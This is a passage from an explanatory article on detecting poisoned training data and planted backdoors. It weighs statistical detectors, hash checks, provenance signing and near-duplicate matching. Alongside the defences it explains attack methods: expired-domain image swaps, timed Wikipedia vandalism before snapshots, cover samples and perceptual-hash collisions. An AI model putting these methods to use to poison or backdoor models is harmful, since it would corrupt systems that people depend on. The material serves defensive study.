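# Detecting poisoned training data: dataset fingerprints, spectral signatures and activation clustering, and how much they catch

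## What poisoned training data is and how its detection is measured

Data poisoning means adding or altering training samples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. People who train models seldom make all the samples themselves, and instead download public datasets, copy pages from the web and collect files that users send in. Anyone who can write to one of these sources has some influence over the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning also lists cases outside the laboratory. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under 24 hours of conversation, and at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter.

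A defender who controls the training set can look for poisoned samples before the model goes into use. Researchers have proposed many detectors and usually report one or two rates for each. How useful those rates are depends on the type of poison, how much help the detector was given, and how rare poison is.

### How a patch and a wrong label change a model

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits that researchers use as an easy test. They copied some of the training images, brightened a few pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies wrong labels, so that a 7 with the bright pattern might be labelled 1. They then added the copies to the training set and trained an ordinary image classifier on it.

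Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the total error over all training images. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write that total as the error on clean samples plus the error on poisoned ones, and training treats both alike. The clean images push the network to recognise digits by their shape. Shape doesn't help it label the altered copies as 1, because many clean 7s are labelled 7. The bright pattern distinguishes the copies from those clean 7s, so the network can reduce its error by learning that the pattern means 1. In BadNets, some filters in the network's first layer came to respond specifically to the pattern.

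The poisoned network misread clean digits at most 0.17 percentage points more often than one trained on clean data. On images with the pattern, it gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the feature that activates it is called the trigger. Gu and colleagues point out that testing on held-out data does not reveal the backdoor, because the held-out images are clean. They repeated the experiment with American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The model classified about 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck to it.

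### What the attacker may want, and what happens to the labels

Backdoors are one of three kinds of poisoning that NIST distinguishes by the attacker's aim. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse at everything. The simplest method is to flip labels, which may require changing a large share of the training set. The damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, so the defender can tell that something is wrong. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on one or a handful of inputs that the attacker picked in advance, without anyone altering those inputs when the model is in use. A backdoor affects every input that carries the trigger.

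*Securing AI Systems* (2025) classes backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning. This is logically reasonable, but it helps to separate the two when discussing detection, because the samples that plant a backdoor usually share a trigger, while those in a targeted attack may have no common pattern that a person could identify. NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

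Attacks also differ in what they do to labels. In a dirty-label attack (Guo, Tondi and Barni say "corrupted-label"), the attacker takes images from other classes, adds the trigger and labels them as the target class, as in the digit example. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that the model can then learn the trigger as another feature of that class. Attackers often can't control the labels. For instance, a malware author can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software will label them.

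According to NIST, a clean-label attack typically needs more poisoned samples than a dirty-label one. But it survives inspection far better, because anyone can see that a dirty-label sample, such as a 7 labeled 1, is wrong. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a trial in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisoned samples from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the samples in which the attacker had changed the features but not the labels, which is close to guessing.

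Some attackers add cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct label. This weakens the poison somewhat, because it teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Attackers do it anyway because cover samples also make poisoned and clean samples harder to tell apart inside the model.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, but some authors give the share of one class instead. The backdoor attacks that Han and colleagues tested poison 10% of the target class, which is 1% of the training set when there are ten classes of equal size.

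### What the defender may have

In their 2022 overview, Guo and colleagues distinguish a user who receives a finished model from the party who trains it. The user can only probe the model and watch its inputs, while the trainer can inspect each training sample. All detection of poisoned samples before deployment assumes someone with the trainer's access.

Many statistical detectors need a trained model as well as the data. The defender trains a first model on the suspect data, runs every sample through it, and records each sample's representation, the list of numbers that a chosen layer computes for an input. Poisoned samples may have unusual representations even when their pixels look normal. This method requires a full training run, and the defender will discard the resulting model if it reveals poisoned data.

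Another common aid is a clean reference set, a small collection of samples the defender knows are unpoisoned. Its size varies widely. Guo and colleagues, in their 2025 defence, ask for ten images per class. Han and colleagues list earlier methods that assume 100 clean samples, others that assume 1,000, and one that by default takes a fifth of the training data, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes). Checking that many images is slow, and mistakes can badly hurt detection. A single poisoned image in a reference set of 100 made one detector perform worse than random selection. Given how badly the professional annotators did on clean-label poison, assuming a perfectly clean set is riskier than it looks.

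The defender may also know, or claim to know, the poisoning rate. This helps more than it seems to, because it limits how many false alarms a detector can raise. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, and a detector is given that number and flags exactly 500 images. Even if every flag is wrong, it has flagged only about 1% of the 49,500 clean images. A detector that has to choose its own cut-off might flag 3,000 images and catch nearly all the poisoned ones, yet have a higher false alarm rate.

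Two published detection rates are comparable only if both detectors were given the same information. SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, starts from 20 images verified as clean and two verified as poisoned. In nine tests with targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. None of the methods it outperformed started with a verified poisoned image. The result is good evidence that having two such images helps detection, but it does not show that SAGE would outperform the other methods without them.

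Researchers can also help a detector by accident when they test it. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common errors in every one. One of the ten is setting a detector's threshold on the same data later used to score it. A real defender doesn't have such data, because nobody has marked which examples are poisoned.

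### Known and unknown poison

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) distinguishes systems that look for behaviour specified in advance from systems that flag anything unusual. The similar distinction for training data is between detecting known poison and detecting unknown poison.

Poison is known when someone has already identified the sample or the tool that made it. Defenders use fingerprints to recognise known poison when it appears again. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the code completely, so the hash finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or re-encodes an image, so it can find near copies, with some risk of false matches. Both kinds of hash work without a trained model, but neither can detect a poisoned image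 that nobody has reported.

For unknown poison the defender has to rely on statistics, usually tests that look for unusual groups or outliers in a model's representations. Every such test has to assume something about how poison differs from ordinary data. The most common assumption, called latent separability, is that the poisoned and clean samples of one class lie apart in the representations. NIST cites work by Khaddaj and colleagues which found that, without any assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. If most photographs of one bird species in a dataset had the same photographer's watermark, for example, the model would learn the watermark much as it would learn a planted trigger. NIST adds that these tests work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks.

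The two families overlap somewhat. SAGE uses a couple of known samples to search for unknown ones from the same attack. Another technique, poison forensics, starts from an attack that someone has noticed in a deployed model and traces it back to the training samples responsible. Those samples then count as known, though too late to keep them out of that model's training.

### Detection rate, false positives and precision

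An experimenter who planted the poison knows which samples are poisoned and can compare them with the samples a detector flags. The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.

A detector with a high TPR and a low FPR can still have low precision when few images are poisoned. Suppose a training set has 50,000 images, of which 1%, or 500, are poisoned, and a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. It catches 475 poisoned images and misses 25. It also flags 5% of the 49,500 clean images, which is 2,475. Of the 2,950 images it flags, 475 are poisoned, so its precision is about 16%.

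The cause is the sheer number of clean images. If p is the poisoning rate, then

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

and when p is small, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. With the same detector and the same 50,000 images, only the poisoning rate changes in this table:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Caught (expected) | Clean images flagged (expected) | Precision |
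|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 2,250 | 68% |
| 1% | 500 | 475 | 2,475 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 50 | about 48 | about 2,498 | 1.9% |

For half of the detector's flags to be correct at a 1% poisoning rate, its FPR would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%. Raising its TPR to 100% would only increase precision from 16% to 17%.

Axelsson made this argument about intruders in computer networks. In his example, 20 records out of a million per day belong to an intrusion. Even a system that catches all 20 needs an FPR of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. People tend to overlook how rare their target is, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Arp and colleagues show the same effect with one attack per hundred clean samples, a ratio close to the example above. The usual plot of TPR against FPR looks excellent, but precision is too low for many practical uses.

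The harm from low precision depends on what happens to the flagged samples. Axelsson worried that a security officer who gets too many false alarms would stop reading them. A defender with plenty of data can delete all 2,950 flagged images and lose 5% of the clean ones, which may be tolerable unless the lost clean images come mostly from one rare class. If a person has to check each flagged image, finding one poisoned image takes about six inspections, and the inspector may well approve clean-label poison.

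Papers use the names of detection metrics differently, so results tables are easy to misread. The 2022 overview lists "precision" among the requirements for a detector, then measures it by TPR and by the share of clean samples correctly passed, neither of which is precision. Han and colleagues report 35% to 51% false positives for SAGE on targeted attacks, meaning the share of removed images that were clean. FPR usually means the share of clean images that were removed, which was between about 0.6% and 1% for the same deletions.

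### Why attack success is a separate measure

The attack success rate (ASR) measures how often an attack works on a trained model. For a backdoor, it is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. A targeted attack has no trigger, so experimenters repeat the whole attack many times and count how often the chosen input gets the wrong label. Because ASR is measured on the model rather than on the list of flagged samples, using it to judge a detector requires removing the flagged samples, training a new model on the rest, and measuring ASR again.

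A high detection rate often goes with a low ASR, but a defence can also lower the ASR while missing most of the poisoned data. Han and colleagues report such a case, using a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 that succeeded in 95% of trials without a defence. SAGE removed about 897 images, including 480 of the 500 poisoned ones. EPIC, a method that drops isolated samples during training, removed about 20,174 images, but only about 60 of them were poisoned. Deleting the same share of the dataset (40%) at random would be expected to remove about 200 poisoned images. Both methods brought the ASR down to 5%, or one trial in 20. EPIC may have worked despite its poor detection because dropping samples in the middle of training disturbs an attack in ways that a count of deletions does not capture.

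The same paper also tests SAGE on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set with 200 classes. SAGE removed only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but the ASR still fell from 30% to 10%. The paper suggests that the attack needs a large enough share of the poisoned images to remain. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because, with 20 trials, the drop is only from six successes to two.

The detector in the worked example also misses 25 poisoned images, about 0.05% of the data, which may be enough for some attacks to work. We can't tell from the detection rate alone whether they will. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which the performance of attacks varied substantially with the training procedure, the type of network and the dataset, so the same 25 images could be enough to compromise one model but not another.

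## Checking web-scale datasets against published hashes

Cryptographic hashes work well against one kind of poisoning, in which the attacker replaces an image after a dataset's publisher has listed it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that many large image datasets were open to such replacements, and measured how much good data the hash check throws away.

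### How the image behind an address can change

Publishers release many of the largest image datasets as an index, a table of web addresses and captions, and users download the images from the original websites. Publishers do this partly to avoid copyright and privacy problems and partly because of size. The images in LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned images, would take up several hundred terabytes.

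The index stays fixed, but the files at the addresses it lists can change. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can take over the name and put new files at the old addresses. The index keeps the original captions, so the new owner could replace a photograph captioned "red bicycle" with any other image. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's publisher and later users see different content at the same address.

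"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each for no more than about $60 a year. COYO-700M, with 747 million images, took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000. People were also still downloading the older datasets. To measure this, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

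Replacing a small number of images can be enough to poison a model. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset), left the captions unchanged, and trained a model that matches images with captions. Attempts to make it misclassify one chosen image succeeded 60% of the time, and attempts to make an image generator's safety filter reject a chosen image succeeded more than 90% of the time.

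### Comparing the download with the original

To prevent this, the publisher downloads each image *x* when building the dataset, computes its hash H(*x*), and stores it in the index beside the address. A user who later downloads a file *x′* from that address computes H(*x′*) and discards the image if the two hashes differ.

Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces 256-bit codes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code as a given one, so an attacker who buys the domain can't serve a poisoned image that passes the check, even if it differs from the original by one pixel.

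Comparing hashes detects effectively 100% of images swapped after hashing. This rate follows from the design of the hash function, whereas most detection rates for poison have to be estimated by planting poison in a dataset. The defender doesn't need a clean reference set or a guess at the poisoning rate. But the check depends on an index that nobody has tampered with, since someone who can edit the index can change the hash along with the address.

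### The cost of exactness

Exact matching also rejects images with harmless changes. Websites often recompress, crop or resize their images, or upload sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues measured how often this happens using Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a 2018 dataset for which they had the original image files. They downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash.

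The other 1.8 million would all fail the check. If none of them are poisoned, the false positive rate among the images still online is

1.8 million / 2.9 million ≈ 62%.

This is much higher than the 5% in the previous section's worked example. It may overstate the waste, because some of the 1.8 million addresses probably now lead to a different picture, such as an advertisement. The original caption no longer fits such a picture, so the dataset is better off without it even though it isn't poison. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many of the changed images are like this.

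The hash check also has very low precision. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought domains hosting about 0.08% of CC3M, or roughly 2,600 images. The check would catch all of them, along with 1.8 million others, so about one flagged image in 700 would be poisoned. The downloading software can delete every flagged image, but the user loses the clean ones too. Only a third of the original dataset is left after removing the dead links and the mismatches. The losses are probably uneven, since the dataset loses every image from a website that recompresses its whole archive.

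### Why perceptual hashes don't solve the problem

Checking with a perceptual hash would keep many of those 1.8 million images, because the hash records only rough features of a picture, such as its pattern of light and dark. COYO-700M was released with perceptual hashes.

Because a perceptual hash discards detail, many different images share the same hash. Anyone can run the hash function, so an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's. Some poisoned images may not need adjusting, because perceptual hashes are designed to ignore small changes such as a faint pattern added to the original photograph.

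| What happened to the image | SHA-256 check | Perceptual check |
|---|---|---|
| The website recompressed or resized it | Fails (false alarm) | Usually passes |
| An attacker swapped in an unrelated image | Fails | Usually fails |
| An attacker swapped in an image designed to match | Fails | Can pass |
| An attacker poisoned it before the publisher computed the hash | Passes | Passes |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes "would not meaningfully prevent" their attack. They base this on earlier studies in which researchers fooled such hashes, and did not test it on these datasets. The conclusion seems right for an attacker who knows which hash the publisher uses, but a perceptual check would still stop a careless attacker. They leave the question of how much protection it gives in practice for later work.

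### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. They searched for domains that had changed owner since the dataset came out and now served different images. In CC3M, they checked every domain with more than ten images. A perceptual comparison found one domain, whose new owner, a speculator, returned an advertisement for every image request. A comparison of cryptographic hashes found two more, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse for a time and had re-encoded the images.

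The search of LAION-400M was less thorough because the original image files no longer existed. The dataset's makers had kept only representations from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, so the researchers compared those. By August 2022, nine months after release, 183 million images, about 45% of the dataset, had changed by more than a strict threshold. Even a comparison of representations can therefore flag a great many images if the threshold is strict. The changed images were spread across 4.2 million domains. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

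This is decent evidence that nobody had attacked either dataset on a large scale by buying domains, but much weaker evidence against a small attack. The LAION-400M search could have missed a thousand images spread over unexamined domains, or images designed to keep nearly the same CLIP representation. The search also doesn't cover attackers who broke into a website without buying its domain.

### Poison that was there before the hash

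A matching hash shows that the user has the same file as the publisher, but not that the file was clean when the publisher downloaded it.

Wikipedia's operators, for example, don't allow crawlers on the live site. Instead, they publish a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, which many developers use to train language models. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but if an article is copied before they do, the vandalised text stays in that copy permanently. The schedule is predictable, so an attacker could time an edit to appear just before the article is copied. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

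"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" uses 18 months of editing records to estimate how many Wikipedia articles an attacker could poison by editing them just before a snapshot is taken. No edits were made for the study. The estimate is 6.5% of articles for English Wikipedia and ranges from 0.95% to 25.3% for the other languages studied. According to the paper, bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these rates. But if Wikipedia published a SHA-256 hash of each snapshot, any poisoned articles in it would pass the check, because all users would download the same poisoned file.

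Delaying the release of Wikipedia copies helps more than hashing them. In the editing records, editors undid about half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. If Wikipedia held each copy for a day and applied trusted editors' corrections before releasing it, about a fifth as much vandalism would get through. This only works for edits that somebody notices, so an attacker has a better chance with subtle changes or in a language with few editors.

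Image datasets can have a similar gap. CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images, includes SHA-256 hashes, which *DataComp* (Gadre et al., 2023) describes as a "safeguard for data poisoning". According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025), Gadre and colleagues took addresses and captions from web archives made between 2014 and 2022, then downloaded the images. If a domain changed hands in between, the hash would describe the new owner's image, and every later user would get a match. No one found this in the audit, but COYO-700M had expired domains on its release day, which suggests that such gaps are common.

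The audit did find other unwanted content. CommonPool includes images that show credit card numbers and passport numbers, and the auditors estimate that it has at least 136,000 images of résumés. All of these would pass a hash check as long as the files hadn't changed.

An image hash also doesn't protect the caption or label, so a dirty-label attack that changes only labels leaves every image hash intact. LAION-5B had the reverse problem. Its makers at first published hashes of the image addresses and captions, which would not have revealed a swapped image.

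### Signed records of where data came from

Provenance records extend the check to labels and to the later steps of training. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, describe one such system, VAMP, which they adapted from a system for authenticating news photographs and video. The dataset's creator lists SHA-2 hashes (the family that includes SHA-256) of the data and labels in a manifest and signs it with a private key. For a large dataset, the manifest holds a separate hash for each chunk, so users can check the chunks in parallel or during training.

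Before training, the user checks the signature with the creator's public key, recomputes the hashes, and stops if anything differs. The resulting model gets its own manifest, with pointers back to the manifests of its training data. If someone later discovers poison in a dataset, they can use these pointers to find the models that used it. VAMP also writes manifests to a public ledger that preserves the order of publication, which makes records hard to backdate.

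Stokes and colleagues assume that the signing authorities, computers and software are all secure. If an insider poisons the data before the creator signs the manifest, the signature is still valid, so the system would detect none of this poison. Stokes and colleagues built the system but report no detection rate.

Signing billions of separate hashes would be cumbersome, so *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) uses a hash tree, which needs only one signature. In the simplest version, the publisher hashes every sample, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until a single root hash remains, which the publisher then signs.

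To check one sample, a user doesn't need the rest of the dataset. Let *a*₀ be the sample's hash and *b*₀ the hash it was paired with. The user computes

*a*₁ = H(*a*₀ | *b*₀), *a*₂ = H(*a*₁ | *b*₁), and so on,

where the bar means placing one code after the other and each *b* is the neighbouring hash at that level. If the last result equals the signed root, the sample was in the dataset when the publisher signed it. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, so CommonPool's 12.8 billion images would need 34 steps.

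Berghoff also stores the model's initial weights, the training method and the order of the samples in the tree. A checker can then repeat the training and confirm that it yields the same model. Since that takes a lot of computation, the checker may prefer to repeat only some stages, chosen at random. If *a* of *m* stages are false and the checker repeats *v* of them, the chance of missing every false stage is roughly e^(−*av*/*m*). If 5 of 2,500 stages are false and the checker repeats 50, that chance is about 90%. Spot checks therefore provide little protection against someone who tampers with only a few stages.

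Even a complete check only confirms which data the trainer used. Berghoff says it does not show the data are free of poison, and that showing this requires a separate detection method.

### Official guidance and current practice

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance on securing training data. CISA's announcement, *AI Data Security*, only outlines the guidance, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the full text. The agencies advise publishers to attach a cryptographic hash to all the raw data they list, and users to check the hashes when they download the data and discard whatever fails. Following this advice for CC3M in 2023 would have meant discarding 62% of the images still online.

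The guidance also asks publishers to download their own data again periodically, and to remove or flag anything that has changed unless they can verify it is clean. This could reduce the false alarms, because publishers could issue new hashes for images that had only been recompressed. But somebody would have to decide which changes were harmless, and for CC3M that would mean judging 1.8 million images.

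For data held inside an organisation, the agencies recommend an append-only database with a signature for every entry. When someone permanently resizes or crops an image, the new version becomes a separate entry with a note of the change. The organisation checks the database's certificate before each training run and aborts the run if the check fails. This avoids most of the false alarms seen on the web, because the organisation controls the files and knows why they changed.

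General web crawls are harder to protect because no trusted person has seen the original pages, so there is nothing reliable to hash. The agencies suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They advise organisations that can't check the data properly not to use web crawls until better infrastructure exists. Most of the guidance on web datasets comes directly from Carlini and colleagues, so it shows that governments accept their argument but adds no new evidence for it.

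Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the datasets they studied, who then added SHA-256 image hashes to six of the datasets. The table covers the datasets in the revised version of their paper, plus CommonPool, whose index still had image hashes when Hong and colleagues audited it in 2025.

| Dataset | Year of release | Hash of the image itself |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | Cryptographic, added in version 1.2 |
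| FaceScrub | 2014 | Cryptographic |
| VGG Face | 2015 | None |
| CC3M and Conceptual 12M | 2018 and 2021 | SHA-256, added later |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | SHA-256, added later |
| The three parts of LAION-5B | 2022 | SHA-256, added later |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | Perceptual only |
| CommonPool | 2023 | SHA-256 |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC | 2023 | None |

The three datasets in the last row came out after Carlini and colleagues first published their warning. Hashes that publishers added later protect less than the table suggests, because they only reveal swaps made after someone downloaded the copy used for hashing.

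A published hash helps only if the user's software checks it. PubFig and FaceScrub, two datasets of celebrity faces, had hashes but no official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. The PubFig script required the user to run a separate program to do so.

Larger datasets mostly rely on a tool called img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests the researchers logged. The researchers added an option to check SHA-256 hashes. As of October 2026, this option is still off by default, according to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, though a dataset's own download script can turn it on. The tool also computes and stores a SHA-256 hash of each file it downloads. Users can use this hash to check whether their copy has changed since, but they can't detect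 a file that was replaced before download unless they compare its hash with the publisher's.

The documentation recommends the check for users who want to be "extra safe", and warns that some of the images it removes are still good. Its example uses MD5, an older hash function for which researchers have long been able to create two different files with the same hash. An attacker who made the original image could therefore prepare a harmless version and a poisoned version with the same hash, and swap them later. The weakness doesn't let an attacker match the hash of somebody else's existing photograph, which is what someone who takes over an expired domain would usually have to do. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind, so there is little reason to choose MD5 if the publisher offers both.

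### Fingerprints left in a trained model

So far, "dataset fingerprint" has meant a code computed from a file, which a defender can compare with a publisher's list or with a list of samples already known to be poisoned. In work on data ownership, the term instead means a statistical trace that a dataset leaves in a model. The dataset's owner looks for this trace to find out whether someone trained the model on the data without permission.

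In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a test of this kind for language models. It assumes the owner can only send questions to the model and read its answers. The test measures how closely many of these answers resemble the owner's data in meaning and word choice, then checks whether the resemblance is too strong for a model that wasn't trained on the data.

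Huang and colleagues contrast their test with two older approaches. Watermarking requires the owner to mark the data before anyone copies it. Membership inference tests whether a model predicts particular records unusually well. In one of their examples, a trainer paraphrased about 7,000 real conversations between patients and doctors before using them. Membership inference then wrongly pointed to a set of synthetic conversations that the trainer hadn't used. Huang and colleagues report that their test still worked after paraphrasing.

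A cryptographic hash would be useless for that job because paraphrasing changes every file. Huang and colleagues' test is unsuited to finding poison before deployment because it needs a finished model and evaluates the dataset only as a whole. A positive result would only mean that the model had learned from the owner's data, including any poison in it.

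## Recognising poison that has already been identified

A blocklist stores fingerprints of samples that someone has identified as poisoned, whereas a published hash list covers good files. The defender rejects new samples that match the blocklist. A match can mean that two files are identical, that their content is nearly the same, or that a model represents the two samples in nearly the same way. Looser matching catches more variants of the known poison but raises more false alarms.

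The defender can find exact copies of known poisoned samples by storing the SHA-256 hash of each one in a blocklist. Looking up a new file takes almost no time, even if the list has millions of entries. But a blocklist misses poisoned files that have changed, even if the changes are harmless ones of the kind that cause false alarms with a list of good files. If poisoned images changed at the same rate as the images in CC3M, a SHA-256 blocklist made in 2018 would have missed 62% of those still online in 2023, even if the attacker did nothing.

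A perceptual hash would find most of the recompressed copies. It may also match harmless images, because attackers often start from a clean photograph. For example, a poisoned BadNets digit could easily match the clean digit it was copied from.

### Near-duplicate matching in text

For text, the usual method is to cut each document into short overlapping runs of words, called shingles, and count how many shingles two documents share. Suppose the blocklist contains this hotel review:

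*the hotel was clean and the staff were friendly*

With three words per shingle, the nine words give seven shingles: "the hotel was", "hotel was clean", and so on up to "staff were friendly". Now suppose a new dataset contains the same review with "helpful" as the last word. It also has seven shingles, six of which are in the original. The Jaccard similarity *J* is the number of shingles found in both texts divided by the number found in either:

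*J* = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 6 / 8 = 0.75.

Comparing complete sets of shingles would be slow for billions of documents. MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder devised in the 1990s to find duplicate web pages, replaces each set with a short list of numbers. A hash function assigns every shingle a number that is in effect random, and the defender keeps only the smallest number for each text. The defender then repeats this with other hash functions. Here is the process with four functions and invented numbers:

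| Shingle | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the hotel was | both | 52 | 40 | 81 | 14 |
| hotel was clean | both | 17 | 93 | 38 | 76 |
| was clean and | both | 88 | 26 | 55 | 67 |
| clean and the | both | 31 | 71 | 90 | 49 |
| and the staff | both | 64 | 58 | 9 | 33 |
| the staff were | both | 45 | 35 | 62 | 85 |
| staff were friendly | known review | 73 | 12 | 47 | 58 |
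| staff were helpful | new review | 29 | 66 | 23 | 21 |
| **Smallest, known review** | | 17 | 12 | 9 | 14 |
| **Smallest, new review** | | 17 | 26 | 9 | 14 |

The two reviews match on three of the four numbers. For each function, their numbers match whenever the shingle with the smallest number overall is in both texts. Each of the eight shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number, and six are in both texts, so the chance of a match is 6/8, which is *J*. The share of numbers that match therefore estimates *J*. Getting exactly 0.75 from four functions is luck, but with 128 functions the typical error is about 0.04.

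The defender still has to avoid comparing every new document with every blocklist entry. A common solution is to divide the 128 numbers into 16 bands of eight, and compare two documents only if they agree on a whole band. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − *J*⁸)¹⁶.

This formula shows what rewriting does to the match:

| Change to the known review | Shared shingles | *J* | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
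| None | 7 of 7 | 1 | 100% |
| Last word replaced | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 82% |
| "clean" replaced with "tidy" | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 1% |
| "the rooms were spotless and everyone at the desk was kind" | 0 of 16 | 0 | 0% |

Replacing a word in the middle lowers *J* more than replacing the last word because it breaks three shingles instead of one. Small edits lower *J* much less in long documents. Changing one word in the middle of a 300-word article leaves *J* at about 0.98. But a paraphrase that changes every third word breaks every three-word shingle, however long the article is. Shorter shingles would survive more rewriting but would also match more unrelated text.

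Near-duplicate matching, like perceptual hashing, can also flag the clean original of a poisoned sample. If an attacker inserts a three-word trigger into a clean 300-word article, *J* between the two versions is also about 0.98, so the search flags both. The defender can compare them, and the words that differ may reveal the trigger. Searching for those words would then find other samples with the same trigger, even in unrelated articles.

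### CalTrain and similar representations

A model may give two samples similar representations even when few of their words or pixels match. Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, used this to trace a wrong answer back to training records. CalTrain is a system for organisations that want to train a model together without showing each other their data. Contributors encrypt their samples, and only a protected part of the server's processor can decrypt them. Nobody can look through the whole training set for poison, so CalTrain keeps four things about each sample:

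- its representation in the layer just before the model's output
- its label
- the contributor who supplied it
- a cryptographic hash of the sample.

When a user notices a wrong answer, CalTrain computes the representation of the input that caused it. It then ranks the training samples labelled with that answer by their distance from the input. The records show who supplied the closest samples, and the investigator asks those contributors for the originals. A contributor can't pass off a harmless substitute, because its hash wouldn't match the one on record.

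Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model with a backdoor that made it identify anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley when a small stamp appeared in the corner of the photograph. For a stamped photograph of the director Ridley Scott, the nine closest training samples were all poisoned. For one of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, six of the nine were poisoned and the other three were photographs of women mislabelled as Buckley. The mislabelling was in the original public dataset. Of the 1,000 images listed for Buckley, about 24% were clearly of someone else, and another 26% were no longer online.

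A stamped photograph of Buckley himself led only to ordinary photographs of him, as expected when the model identifies him correctly. An investigator therefore has to start from an input that the model got wrong. These three examples show that the search can work, but the paper gives no overall detection rate.

A defender could store the representations of confirmed poison as a blocklist and use the same distance search to find similar samples in new data. Representations from different models aren't comparable, so the defender has to run the old and new samples through the same model. The choice of model also matters, because a model that has never learned the trigger may not encode it and may put each stamped face near other photographs of the same person. The face model had already learned the stamp, and its representations put stamped faces close together.

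### Poison Forensics

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a group of training samples caused a failure by making the model forget them and checking whether it still gives the wrong answer. This is a more direct test than finding the samples closest to the failing input, which may not have caused the failure.

They work with groups because a single poisoned sample usually has very little effect. They also tried influence functions, a standard way to estimate how much each sample contributed to an answer. Precision and detection rate were both below 69% on a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days.

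Poison Forensics needs the model, all its training data and one input that the attack caused it to misclassify. It doesn't need to know the type of attack or the poisoning rate, though it assumes that at most half of the data is poisoned. The search has four steps:

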